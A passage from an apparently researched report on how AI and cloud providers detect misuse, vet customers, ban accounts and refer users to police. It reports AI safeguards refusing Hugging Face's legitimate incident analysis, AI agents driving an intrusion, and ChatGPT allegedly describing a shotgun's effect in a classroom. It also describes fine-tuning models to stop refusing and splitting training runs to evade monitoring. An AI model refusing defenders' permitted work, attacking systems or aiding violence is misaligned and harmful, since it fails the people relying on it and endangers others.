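| Network traffic | Requests and answers | Amount and destination | Amount and destination, mostly between the rented machines |
| Chip use | Amount of use per account | Number of chips, hours and often how hard they work | Number of chips, hours and often how hard they work |
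| Content | Prompts and outputs | Normally none | Normally none |
| Signs of abuse | Payment fraud, flagged prompts, sudden changes in use | Payment fraud, complaints about attacks from the server | Payment fraud, large training runs that the customer has not declared |

A cloud company that runs the model itself, as AWS does on Bedrock, can use the same detection methods as any other AI provider. It also has the same problems with dual-use requests and with customers whose prompts it doesn't keep.

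A cloud provider sees much less when customers run the model themselves. Suppose a fraudster rents a server with eight AI chips and uses an open-weight model to write messages for a romance scam. The provider sees a paid bill, the IP address the customer logs in from, and chips that are busy most of the day. A business that answers customers' questions with the same model would look much the same. A careful fraudster would send the messages from somewhere else, so nobody would complain about the server, and the only familiar warning sign might be a stolen card.

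A customer who is training a model has no victims yet, so there is nobody to complain. The cloud company may notice that someone is training a very large model, but this matters only if the customer has broken a rule, such as a duty to tell the government first. A much smaller job may be more worrying. A customer can use a few chips to retrain an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and the cloud company can't easily tell this from a business adapting a model to its own needs.

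### Monitoring patterns of computing

A cloud company can estimate how much computing a customer has used from its billing records:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold for developers to report a training run at 10²⁶ operations, which they estimated would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days. At that rate, the fraudster's eight chips would do about 1/22,500 of that work in 30 days. A threshold low enough to catch the fraudster would also catch a huge number of ordinary customers.

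The estimate is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs. The company can check by looking at how the chips behave. Training at the largest scale uses tens of thousands of chips that work at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that providers often already collect data on chip activity to improve their services.

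Heim and colleagues also cite research in which software distinguished ten types of AI model by their hardware use, with 95% accuracy. They doubt that the software would do as well in practice, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If 5 of 2,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms alongside the 5 real ones. They therefore suggest asking customers to declare their plans, comparing these with the software's result, and following up when the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

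A customer could still try to hide a training run. Billing records are very hard to falsify, but the customer could disguise the job by changing how it runs, which would probably slow it down. The customer could also split the work between companies, much as money launderers break up a payment to stay below a reporting limit. A developer could reach 10²⁶ operations by using 60,000 chips for 30 days at each of three companies, and no company would see more than a third of the operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want companies to monitor how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. In this example, each company would see that the customer was using enough chips to reach the 10²⁶ threshold within 90 days, which is a reason to ask questions.

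Thresholds for training would also miss gains from using more computing each time a model answers, for instance by letting it try many solutions and combine the best. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), whose paper also discusses cloud monitoring, count these among "non-model gains", meaning improvements in an AI system's abilities that don't come from a better underlying model. They cite a small Qwen model that performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini with a technique of this kind. The extra computing appears on the customer's bill, but ordinary businesses also run AI agents on long tasks, so heavy use by itself is weak evidence of misuse.

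### Selective inspection and its limits

Goemans and colleagues suggest that a cloud company that serves the model itself combine several weak signals. If a classifier flags dangerous content and the same customer's compute use jumps, the company could examine the specific records that triggered the alarm, unless the customer is a verified user whose legitimate work explains the activity.

The company has fewer cases to examine if it looks only at customers who both set off the classifier and have a sudden jump in use. Suppose that 0.1% of innocent customers do the first and 1% do the second. If the two were unrelated, only 1 innocent customer in 100,000 would do both, but they are often related. A security firm that starts searching a client's software for flaws is likely to do both at once, and so is a criminal searching the same software. To tell them apart, the company may still need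 to know who the customer is.

Encryption can stop the company from inspecting content. It has long protected data in storage and as it crosses a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects data during processing, using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. Heim and colleagues report that many modern AI chips and data-centre processors have one.

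The same technology could help with oversight by letting a customer prove that a training run left out a certain dataset, or that a model had passed a safety test, without showing the cloud company anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. A criminal has no reason to volunteer a proof, so the cloud company would have to make it a condition of renting the chips. Even a reliable proof of which model a customer was running wouldn't show what the customer wanted it for.

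Premise 5, that providers can detect misuse in time, is therefore weaker for rented chips than for model APIs. Cloud companies can probably detect very large training runs. They will miss most small-scale misuse unless it causes complaints or the customer pays with a stolen card.

### How a cloud company checks its customers

A company that can't see what its customers are doing can still try to find out who they are. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) describes how cloud companies do this. IaaS (infrastructure as a service) is the industry's term for renting out servers, storage and networks.

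1. The company collects the customer's IP address, location, email domain, business and payment details, along with information about the device.
2. Software looks for mismatches and for patterns it has seen in earlier frauds. For example, the customer may give an address in Ohio but connect through a virtual private network, which hides their real location.
3. If the risk seems high, the company asks for more. It may tell the customer to turn off the private network, or to hold an identity document up to a camera. In rare cases it pays a specialist to verify the customer's identity.
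4. After sign-up, the company pays closer attention to new accounts, accounts that become active after a long silence, and accounts that resemble ones it has closed. It may check these customers again.

The first two steps take an honest customer almost no time, so companies prefer to save the third for doubtful cases. None of the steps is foolproof, especially now that AI can generate convincing documents, faces and voices.

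Banks call this kind of work "know your customer", which covers both checking people's identity when they open an account (the customer identification programme) and watching how they use it. Heim and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants enough chips to train a frontier model should face the more thorough checks that banks reserve for risky clients. These can include finding out who ultimately owns the business and commissioning an intelligence report on it. Such checks would be far too expensive for someone renting a single server, but they would apply only to the very few customers who need tens of thousands of chips.

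### The American proposal

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule that would make American cloud companies verify and record the identities of their foreign customers. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked American targets from them, and abandoned the accounts before anyone could investigate. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train very large models.

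In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule covering both orders. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, each company would need a written identification programme suited to its risks and would have to make sure that its foreign resellers followed the rule. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the draft covers services on which customers can run software of their choice. That includes rented chips but probably not an ordinary model API, where customers send prompts to software the provider has chosen.

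Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could exempt a company from the identification programme if it had good enough measures against abuse. Joining a consortium to share data about abuse would count in the company's favour. An exempt company would still have to report on foreign customers who train large models.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. The Commerce Department's rule on identity checks for cloud customers was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

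In November 2026, BIS issued a different rule that also affects cloud companies, an export control that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by using the chips remotely in a third country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre can hardly follow the rule without finding out who owns its large customers.

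### Whether identity checks would help

Identity checks could make bans more effective. If an abuser can open a new account with only an email address, replacing a banned account costs almost nothing. Suppose each new account requires a convincing false identity that costs $100, and the company closes the account after ten days. Staying active would cost about $300 a month in identities alone. That would deter a fraudster who makes $200 a month, but would be unlikely to deter hackers working for a government.

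Checks also leave records that help investigators after an attack, even if the customer has gone. Several proposals for governing AI depend on knowing who rents the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes identity checks in a plan to prevent all training above a fixed limit. Without these checks, a developer could stay under the limit by splitting a training run across seemingly unrelated accounts.

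The most detailed objections are in NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a draft report from a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security. It concludes that the checks in the 2021 order would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The most dangerous of these hackers are the best at passing for Americans, and a rule that covers only foreigners gives them another reason to do so. The checks would also increase demand for stolen identities. Hackers who broke into a cloud company could steal the identity documents it collected from honest customers.

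Resellers create another gap because, as Kelly and Saade point out, they typically know who their customers are but can't see what those customers do on the servers. The cloud company can see the activity but not who the customer is, so neither can easily connect a suspicious server with a suspicious person.

NSTAC also heard that checks could drive away honest customers. One company said its business had suffered in a country that required them, because customers didn't want to hand over the information. People living under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their security police would learn what they were doing. European governments might see a rule aimed at foreigners as a new form of American surveillance. Small companies would have the most trouble paying to collect and store the data.

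Cloud companies had a strong influence on these arguments. An Amazon executive co-chaired the NSTAC subcommittee. Microsoft paid for part of Kelly and Saade's project, and their working group was made up mostly of cloud providers, which would have to pay for the checks. But one of the government's own witnesses told NSTAC that there was no data on whether the rule would be useful. The committee had no rigorous studies either, so its prediction that checks would fail is based on the judgement of the people it heard from.

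Although hosts have dealt with fraudulent sign-ups for decades, there is little evidence from hosting on whether identity checks reduce abuse. The large comparisons of hosting providers measured size, price and software security, but not how companies vetted their customers. The closest evidence is that domain name registrars that checked an email address or phone number had far fewer malicious registrations. But an email check is much weaker than an identity check, and it may work mainly by stopping automated sign-ups.

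The bulletproof host MaxiDed shows how vetting can fail. Its merchants signed up with legitimate hosts as ordinary retail customers. Even if a merchant had shown a genuine passport, the legitimate host would have known nothing about the person who later used the server.

A cloud company could get better evidence by asking a random half of slightly suspicious new customers for an identity document, then comparing how much abuse came from each half. If checks cut the share of abusive accounts from 2% to 1%, the company would need about 2,300 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also count the honest customers who gave up when it asked for a document. It would need help from its competitors to find out whether the abusers had gone elsewhere.

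Banned customers would have other hosts to go to. In *Cloud company assisted 17 different government hacking groups, US researchers say*, Satter and Bing quote an executive of the security company CrowdStrike who says that several small hosts rent out servers for cryptocurrency and ask no questions. Such a host might well supply the few chips that a fraudster needs, but it is unlikely to have 60,000 linked chips. Premise 6, that providers can keep banned customers out, is most plausible for very large training runs, because few companies could take on the customer.

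Kelly and Saade think companies should focus on monitoring accounts for as long as they exist instead of checking identity once at the start. They recommend that cloud companies form the consortium that the draft rule mentions. One member of their working group said that attackers now spread their activity over several clouds, so a company may see signs of abuse on a competitor's service but have no power to stop it.

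The members could begin by warning one another about suspicious accounts. Later they could use federated learning, in which each company trains detection software on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the software. Every member would benefit from what the others had learned without seeing their customers' data, though the shared changes can still reveal something about the underlying records. A company can hide this by adding random noise, but too much makes the software less accurate.

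### Trusted access programmes

A provider can also use identity checks to decide what a customer may do, not only whether to give them an account. A trusted access programme gives verified users capabilities that the provider withholds from everyone else. Similarly, Microsoft lets approved customers switch off its content filters, and Anthropic exempts some users from blocking.

Biology is an obvious use for such a programme, because an explanation of how a virus evades the immune system could help someone develop a vaccine or plan an attack. Blocking the question for everyone takes a useful tool away from scientists, but if the provider answers everyone, it has to identify attackers from their prompts alone.

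Verifying some customers through a trusted access programme helps a provider detect misuse among the rest. Suppose that 1,000 researchers and one attacker ask questions that set off a classifier. If 900 of the researchers have joined the programme, they get their answers, and the provider has 101 people left to investigate instead of 1,001. It can then look at each of them much more carefully.

Verified accounts would also be more valuable to thieves. The criminal who attacked about thirty companies to reach an unreleased Claude model shows how much effort some people will put into getting restricted access. A provider would need to protect these accounts better than ordinary ones and keep monitoring them. It should also restrict each member to work in their own field. A vaccine laboratory has no obvious need for help with breaking into networks, so such a request from its account would be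 a good reason to suspect theft.

The hardest decision is whom to admit. A large university can vouch for its staff, but an independent researcher may have nobody to vouch for them, and a student in a country the provider doesn't serve may be unable to apply. Strict rules would exclude many people with good reasons to ask, but if the rules were lenient, a plausible website would be enough to get in. Providers could exclude fewer of these people by accepting other proof, such as published work or a reference from an existing member, though checking it takes staff time.

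Trusted access also depends on the provider controlling the capability. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, people who fail the check can download it instead. A cloud company could still reserve its largest clusters for customers it has investigated, but this would not stop anyone from running a downloaded model on a single rented server.

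## Mistaken enforcement, privacy and reports to the police

Measures against abuse also affect honest customers, who may lose their service by mistake or have a stranger read their prompts. Premise 7 is that these harms are acceptable. Researchers have tested hosting providers for one kind of mistake by complaining about pages they knew were harmless.

### False complaints to hosts

When Canali and colleagues tested how hosts handled real attacks, they also sent complaints about clean pages containing only a picture and a list of news stories. In one, an invented visitor objected that a page offended his religious views, and in another he suspected phishing. Of the 19 hosts that received these complaints, five acted or threatened to act, five declined, and nine never replied.

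One host suspended the account on the same day. Another deleted every page on the site, and a third reset the customer's password and disabled the home page and the picture, treating them as malicious files. The other two threatened to suspend the customer but never did, one of them in response to the religious complaint.

Eight of the nine silent hosts had also ignored complaints about real phishing and malware, as had two of the hosts that believed a false complaint. A low number of wrongful takedowns can therefore mean either that an abuse desk checks its reports carefully or that it doesn't read them.

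Three other hosts, which seemed to share a support service, closed all the researchers' accounts after real complaints about two of those accounts. The researchers hadn't yet used some of the others in an attack. The hosts were right that one group owned all the accounts, but an innocent customer who shares an office or a payment card with an abuser could lose an account in the same way. AI providers risk making this mistake when they ban linked accounts together.

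Copyright complaints are harder to judge than phishing complaints because the page may not show who owns the text. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes a 2003 test in which Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, with a British and an American provider. They then complained on behalf of an invented foundation. The British provider removed the text within 24 hours. The American provider first asked for a declaration of good faith, and the researchers stopped there.

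Nas ran a larger test for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Ten Dutch providers hosted an 1871 text by Multatuli, with a note that it was in the public domain. An invented lawyer with a Hotmail address claimed the copyright, and seven providers removed the text, the fastest in three hours. One sent the complainant the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked. Only one provider, XS4ALL, showed any sign of having read the page.

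The customers in this test deliberately never answered their provider. A real customer who objected might have kept the page online, so such complaints would probably succeed less often against customers who respond.

### Why a host may remove first

Under European law, hosts that learned of apparently illegal material had to act quickly or risk liability for it. Suppose that a complaint has a probability p of being justified, that ignoring a justified complaint costs the host L, and that removing a lawful page costs it c in lost business. Removing the page is cheaper for the host whenever

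p × L > (1 − p) × c.

If L is $50,000 and c is $100, the host saves money by removing the page even if only 1 in 400 such complaints is justified. Checking the complaint would also take staff time. The host's customer suffers most of the harm from a mistaken removal, and Nas found no adequate penalty for wrongful takedown in Dutch practice.

American copyright law gives the customer more protection. A complainant who acts in bad faith risks a penalty for perjury. The customer can also send a counter-notice, and the provider must then restore the material within 10 to 14 working days. But in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), providers said that customers rarely used counter-notices and that the procedure was impractical.

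Urban and colleagues also checked a random sample from more than 108 million copyright requests, most of which asked Google to remove search results. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity, and about 1 in 25 targeted material that didn't match the work the sender wanted to protect. Google was acting on 97.5% of requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, so it must have honoured most of the questionable ones.

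Some requests were classed as questionable merely because they described the work poorly, so a questionable request isn't necessarily wrong. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample consists mainly of requests to Google and doesn't represent all takedown requests. This criticism is fair, since most of the providers that Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed received relatively few notices and still had people review them.

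The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) notes that many studies of excessive removal come from people with a particular interest in free expression, and that there is less evidence on providers that fail to remove unlawful material. The Dutch host whose records police seized, for example, almost never passed copyright complaints on to its customers.

False complaints are a smaller danger to API customers than to hosting customers, because outsiders can't see prompts and rarely have anything to complain about. But an AI provider has a similar incentive to act too readily. Banning an innocent customer loses one subscription, while leaving a dangerous one active could lead to a lawsuit or a scandal.

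### Bans and appeals at AI companies

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and earlier editions, the oldest of which is Anthropic (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
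| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. The totals don't show whether the company was making more mistakes or had become more willing to correct them.

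The totals also don't show how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 reversals include only the mistakes Anthropic recognised, and there were only 3.5% as many appeals as bans. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts would have been banned by mistake. The true number is probably much lower, because an honest customer has more reason to appeal than someone with thousands of fraudulent accounts. The totals also mix consumers with businesses, and serious misuse with offences such as signing up from an unsupported country.

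OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no overall totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI and Anthropic also report on their enforcement under the EU's Digital Services Act, but only for some services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and several other products but not the API, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of Claude.ai.

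The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed under the Act. That rate is about three times Anthropic's latest, but it covers deleted posts as well as closed accounts. A high rate can also mean either careless first decisions or thorough appeals.

Users have also complained about the appeals process. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign, claims that ordinary users who lose an account get only "a form and silence". The campaign can't show how common this is, but Anthropic has warned on its support page that replies to appeals were taking longer than normal.

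### Losing a website and losing a model account

A wrongly suspended website disappears for all its visitors, which can ruin a small shop in its busiest week. But an owner with a backup can often move the site to another host and point the domain name there. A business that wrongly loses its account with an AI provider keeps its website, but every feature that depends on the model stops working. It can switch to another company's model, though it may have to rewrite its prompts and test its software again, because models respond differently to the same prompt.

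| | Suspended website | Banned model account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Ordinary customers should get a warning and time to fix the problem | Anthropic warns API customers about repeated violations, and OpenAI may warn users |
| Reasons | The host can point to a page or file | OpenAI "may" give details and reasons |
| Appeal | The customer cleans up the site and asks the host to restore it | Anthropic has a form, and OpenAI accepts appeals by email |
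| Who can check the decision | Anyone who saw the page | The provider and the customer, if either still has the prompts |

The hosts that suspended Canali and colleagues' accounts usually explained how to reopen them. The customer had to remove the malicious files, change the passwords and promise to follow the rules. One host also asked for an identity card. Hosts that terminated accounts refused to restore them and wanted the customer to leave.

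Anthropic lets banned users of its consumer plans export their data, though it may limit the export depending on the violation. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which locks out members whose own accounts are in good standing, though they can ask for a review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company will reverse a ban if an appeal succeeds, but does not promise to explain every ban.

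A provider has good reason to withhold some details, since a fraudster who learns which message triggered the classifier can avoid triggering it again. But an innocent customer can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. Naming the rule and the approximate date would often be enough for honest customers to explain their activity, and would reveal little about the classifier.

Independent review would help if the reviewers could see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms fail to provide the content in the vast majority of account suspension cases. Reviewing a ban from a model API could be even harder, because the customer might have to show confidential prompts to an outside reviewer, and a provider operating under zero data retention might not have the prompts at all.

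### Refusals that hinder defenders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff first tried to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events from the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the record contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

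According to Fortune (2026), the models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had driven the attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. The refusals didn't stop the investigation, but a company without the chips or staff to run such a model might have had no quick alternative.

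One incident can't show how often this happens, and an average error rate can hide it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 harmless queries comes from someone investigating an attack, and a classifier refuses half of the investigators' queries. The refusals would add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall error rate, but they would make the model nearly useless to investigators.

Trusted access programmes could solve much of this problem, but only for defenders who join before an attack. Hugging Face advises companies to keep a capable model ready on their own computers, which also keeps stolen passwords and other evidence in-house. It doesn't think providers should abandon their safeguards. But if many defenders follow its advice, AI providers will lose honest customers whose work could have helped them learn to tell defence from attack.

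### The privacy of prompts

An abuse desk can look at a phishing page without invading anyone's privacy, because the page is public. Hosts also store private material, such as email and customer databases, but they rarely have to open it to confirm a report of phishing. An AI provider has no public page to check, so it has to screen everyone's prompts to find the few that are abusive. The prompts it screens may contain a patient's symptoms, a lawyer's notes on a client or the source code of an unreleased product.

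Providers mainly reply that software does nearly all the screening. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, human reviewers would read 194, about half of which would be innocent. Most customers would therefore never have their work read by a person. But some may still avoid asking about an illness or a crime if they know that software is scanning for suspicious questions. Software can also do harm without a human reader if its output leads directly to a ban.

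Providers also limit what their reviewers can do. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff see flagged material in secure systems and have a duty of confidentiality. Customers can't check this themselves, so they have to trust the company or an outside auditor.

Deleting prompts sooner leaves less for a thief to steal or a government to demand, but it also makes slow patterns of misuse harder to find. OpenAI received 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other data. OpenAI (2026) says its policy is to disclose data only in response to a valid legal demand or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety.

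A provider can learn some things without looking at individuals. Software could sort conversations by subject and report only the totals for large groups, which might show that requests for fake invoices had doubled in a month. This is enough to decide which classifier to improve. Banning someone still requires examining their account, so aggregate analysis can reduce the reading of private prompts but can't replace it.

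Premise 7 is most plausible for automated checks that block a single answer, because a mistake usually does little harm and no person needs to read the question. It is less certain for bans, because they can seriously harm an honest customer and nobody outside the company knows how many of the people who never appealed had done nothing wrong.

### When a ban is not enough

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, then killed herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

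O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI's threshold for referral at the time was credible and imminent planning, and it found none. The banned user later used a second account despite OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public.

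Suspending a phishing server protects the people who would have visited the page, but banning someone who may be planning violence doesn't protect potential victims in the same way, because an attacker doesn't need a chatbot to carry out a shooting. The provider may also lose its ability to monitor the person. The most important decision in such cases is whether to tell someone who can intervene.

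British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police before the attack. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that its leaders refused. No court has tested the allegation. The province also argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack, but nobody can know what the police would have done with the information eight months earlier.

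OpenAI refused to give the province the chat records. A few days after the lawsuit, The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) covered a published account of the alleged conversations, in which ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If OpenAI's reviewers saw anything like this in June 2025, the company's decision would be much harder to defend.

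OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company considers the risk imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the company found it under the new rules. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

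Some of this work had begun several months before the letter, so probably before the shooting. If OpenAI had applied its new criteria to people it had already banned, it might have reconsidered the attacker's first account in time. Any provider that lowers its threshold could recheck its earlier bans if it still has the records.

A lower threshold also means more reports about people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts in a year over violent content, and five of their owners will later attack someone. If it reports all 10,000, the police get 2,000 reports per attacker. If it reports only the 200 most worrying accounts, and two of those belong to attackers, the police get 100 reports per attacker, but the other three attackers go unreported. An unnecessary police visit can be frightening or even dangerous, and people who fear one may stop talking about violent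 thoughts, including to a chatbot that might have directed them to help.

### The duty to report child abuse material

Providers have much less discretion over images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online services that become aware of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require them to search for it, but Anthropic and OpenAI both do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports and OpenAI made 126,597.

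Reports of child sexual abuse material are easier to get right than reports of threatened violence, because possessing the material is already a crime and the provider doesn't have to predict what anyone will do. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against databases of known images. Only 193 concerned other dangers to children, such as grooming or trafficking, which usually take more judgement to recognise. There is no comparable database for threats of violence, and a user who describes a school shooting may be planning one, writing a novel or trying to cope with having survived one.

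Canada may nevertheless add new duties. Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to have crisis procedures for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). After an account of the shooter's conversations was published, British Columbia's attorney general also asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

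If the law punished only a failure to report, AI providers would have an incentive to report harmless users, just as hosts had an incentive to remove lawful pages. A better law would define the threshold for reporting and protect companies that apply it in good faith. It would also require them to publish how many people they reported and, where the police could say, how many of those reports revealed a real danger. OpenAI's transparency page gives the number of reports it made about child abuse material, but not the number of referrals over possible violence.
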